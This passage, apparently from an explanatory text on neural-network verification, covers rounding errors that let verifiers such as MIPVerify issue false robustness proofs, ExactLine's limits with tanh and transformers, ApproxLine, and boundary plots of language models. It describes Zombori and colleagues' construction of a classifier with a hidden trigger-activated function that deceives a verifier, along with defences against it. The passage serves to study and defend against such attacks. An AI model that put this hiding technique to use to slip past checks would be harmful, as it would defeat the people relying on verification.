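| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
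| Ordinary processor, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but rounds less accurately. The overall rate of 26 per cent does not apply to ordinary photographs, because Jia and Rinard moved each image to the edge of what the verifier could prove. CROWN, a verifier that uses looser bounds, could not prove robustness for any of the adjusted MNIST images, so its imprecision happened to protect it. Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN give a false proof when they also designed the network.

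In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) produced a much larger error by designing a network to exploit rounding. They gave a digit classifier a hidden function that changed its answer when a small pattern appeared in the image. For the altered network, the verifier MIPVerify reported that small changes could cause errors on 4.38 per cent of test images, the same as for the original classifier, but the correct figure was 100 per cent.

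Randomly changing every weight by up to a billionth of its size is a partial defence. It left the classifier's accuracy the same and disabled the hidden function about half the time. In a test where the function still worked after the change, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3 per cent of the test images.

### Which errors carry over to lines

Jia and Rinard's result applies directly to line analysis. In one experiment, they changed a single pixel by at most a millionth, and the network's scores varied irregularly even though no ReLU switched on or off. The changed images all lie on a short line within one piece, where ExactLine would report that the scores change linearly.

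ExactLine gives every score at both ends of each piece, so a user can see where the best score is barely ahead and rounding could affect the answer. The size of a safe lead depends on the software that runs the network. Jia and Rinard's search succeeded in every case where the lead was below 0.00000083, and in one case where it was 0.00032. They warn that guessing a safe lead gives no guarantee. Finding one requires a bound on the total rounding error for one particular implementation, and switching to faster software or a less precise chip can invalidate that bound. They also suggest making the network round to fixed steps, coarse enough that every implementation gets the same result.

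The attack by Zombori and colleagues applies only partly to ExactLine. MIPVerify relies on a general-purpose optimisation program that can rearrange the calculation in ways the user does not control. ExactLine has no such program, but it still has to add up each unit's inputs, and rounding can erase a small number when it is added to a large one, as in the four-digit example. If ExactLine adds the inputs in a different order from the deployed network, it could miss a deliberately hidden pocket.

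Repeating the line analysis with exact fractions would reveal this hidden function, because it also exists in real arithmetic. Zombori and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond by hiding a function that appears only because of the deployed network's rounding. An analysis at higher precision would then miss it.

### Why smooth activations and transformers break the method

ExactLine works because a ReLU layer turns a straight segment into a chain of straight segments, each of which the next layer can divide further. A smooth activation such as tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, turns the segment into a curve.

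Suppose the input to a tanh unit rises at a constant rate from 0 to 2 along a line, and a ReLU in the next layer receives the tanh unit's output minus 0.5. The ReLU's input is −0.5 at the start and about 0.46 at the end. ExactLine's formula would have the ReLU switch on 52 per cent of the way along, but tanh rises steeply at first, so the ReLU actually switches on at 27 per cent. Dividing the line into more pieces reduces the error but never removes it, because no stretch of the curve is straight.

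Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also use operations that are not piecewise linear. An attention layer computes how much each word or image patch should influence the others by multiplying pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. If both numbers equal α, the position along the line, their product is α², which is already curved. The layer then applies softmax, which takes the exponential of each product and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, and uses the results as weights in an average.

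The normalisation usually used in transformers is also not piecewise linear, because it divides a layer's values by a measure of their spread that is recalculated for each input. Batch normalisation doesn't have this problem, because it uses fixed numbers after training. A softmax at the end of a classifier doesn't move the decision boundary, because it turns scores into probabilities without changing their order.

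Language models pose a further difficulty because there is no straight line between two pieces of text. A model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and we can draw a line between two such lists, but most points on that line do not correspond to any text a user could type.

### Bounds and approximations

Without exact pieces, a program can divide the line into short stretches and calculate a range that is certain to contain each unit's value on each stretch. In the tanh example, the ReLU switches on when tanh reaches 0.5. Tanh stays below 0.47 on the first quarter of the line, so the ReLU is off there, and tanh is at least 0.76 on the second half, so the ReLU is on there. The switch must lie in the second quarter, and the program can keep halving the undecided stretch until it is as short as needed.

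In larger networks the ranges become too wide, because the method ignores that units depend on the same input. If u lies between 0 and 1, the method puts u − u between −1 and 1, although u − u is always 0. On a stretch a tenth as long, the range shrinks to between −0.1 and 0.1, so shorter stretches help but require more computation. As with the white areas in DeepPoly's plots, only the undecided stretches could contain an undetected pocket.

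Another option is to approximate the tanh curve with short straight lines that join points on it. If the inputs of neighboring points are h apart, the error is less than 0.1 × h², so a spacing of 0.1 keeps it below 0.001. Later layers can magnify this error, so the program has to carry a bound on it through to the final scores. If each score is off by at most 0.02, an answer that leads by more than 0.04 in the approximate network also has the highest score in the original. Sotoudeh and Thakur planned to extend ExactLine to tanh in future work, using safe linear bounds.

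Attention is harder to bound than tanh because it multiplies and divides quantities that vary together. Bonaert and colleagues (PLDI 2021) presented a method for certifying transformers.

### ApproxLine

Even a piecewise-linear network can divide a line into too many pieces to store. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, ran into this problem when they tested whether a classifier gives the same answer as a face turns. Because blending two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double image, they used an encoder to compress each photograph into a list of 32 or 64 numbers and a decoder to turn such lists back into images. The decoder turns points along the line between two lists into images of a gradually turning face. The classifier then checks each image for 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "young".

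The straight line in the compressed space becomes a complicated path through the space of images. Mirman and colleagues note that better decoders divide it into more pieces. Their program, ApproxLine, starts with the same exact segments as ExactLine. When there are too many, it replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes containing them. It continues to divide the remaining segments exactly, but calculates only ranges for the boxes. ApproxLine is the same as ExactLine if it uses no boxes, and it calculates only ranges if it replaces the whole line with a box at the start.

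ApproxLine also records what share of the line each segment or box represents. In the paper's illustration, a box that represents 60 per cent of the line lies entirely on one side of the decision boundary, so at least 60 per cent of the line gets the same classification. The other 40 per cent is still an exact segment, so the program can calculate where it crosses the boundary. If a box straddles the boundary, its share counts towards the upper bound on the share of the line with a given classification, but not the lower bound.

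Tests of ApproxLine used lines between 100 pairs of celebrity photographs, with a decoder and attribute detector that had nearly 100,000 neurons in total. In under 30 seconds, ApproxLine bounded, to within 0.2 percentage points on average, the share of the line on which an attribute stayed the same. The exact method often ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte graphics card, and sampling often failed to reach the same precision within a minute. On a smaller problem with handwritten digits, the exact method finished but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine.

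For one face, they proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same throughout the turn. In another test they gradually added a moustache to a face, and 30 attributes provably never changed. The detector's answer for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522 and 83.528 per cent of the line. The uncertain 0.006 per cent could still contain tiny stretches where the answer differs. All these results also depend on the decoder, since the detector's answer may change because the decoder drew a poor image.

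Later programs certify classifiers on similar transformations. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) introduced GenProve, which also bounds the share of inputs for which the classifier's answer stays the same. GCERT, by Yuan, Wang and Su, represents many kinds of image change as directions in a generative model's compressed space.

### Plots of language models

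Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) also used sampled grids to plot the decision regions of language models, in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave each model a prompt with up to 256 labelled points, each described by two numbers, and asked it to label every point on a 50 by 50 grid, one at a time. Each plot took 2,500 queries, and they coloured the grid by the answers.

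The plots looked fragmented even when a straight line separated the two classes. Conventional classifiers produced smooth boundaries for the same task. The models included Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, which are much less capable than models from late 2026, so the fragmentation may not occur in current models.

The plots also changed when Zhao and colleagues reordered the examples or renamed the classes. Storing Llama 2 7B's weights with 4 bits instead of 8 changed its answers mainly on inputs where it had been least certain. This is much coarser than the rounding in Jia and Rinard's experiments, but it also affects inputs near the boundary most. Each plot therefore describes one model at one level of precision, with one exact prompt.

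Such a plot can show that a model's regions are irregular, because neighbouring grid points got different answers. With GPT-4o, however, the researchers used its generated token, so an isolated point could be due to chance if the model does not always answer the same way. The plot also cannot rule out further pockets between the grid points. The points are about 2 per cent of the range apart, so a randomly placed square pocket with sides 1 per cent of the range long would contain a grid point only 24 per cent of the time.

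For a simple task like this, testing every possible input would avoid the gaps. If the prompt gives each number to two decimal places between −1 and 1, there are only 40,401 points, about 16 times as many as on the grid. The result would be complete for that prompt and number format.

Full written answers are much harder to map than a choice between two labels. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, treat every possible answer as a separate class. For one version of Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, the number of possible answers has about 170,000 digits. They place the boundary at prompts where the two likeliest answers are equally probable, and measure how close a prompt is to it by

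(log P₁ − log P₂)²,

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of those two answers. Finding the top two among all possible answers is infeasible, so the researchers sample K answers for each prompt and use the two likeliest in the sample.

If the top two answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the measure is 0.16. If the sample misses the second answer and the next most likely answer has a probability of 0.1, the measure rises to 1.2, and the model's preference for the top answer looks stronger than it is. Twenty samples would miss the second answer only about 1 per cent of the time. But even the most likely long answer can have a tiny probability. If that probability is 0.001, a hundred samples miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

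Liang and colleagues prove bounds on the error from sampling K answers instead of using all of them. The bounds apply to each prompt separately, so they don't rule out a pocket among prompts that nobody has tried.
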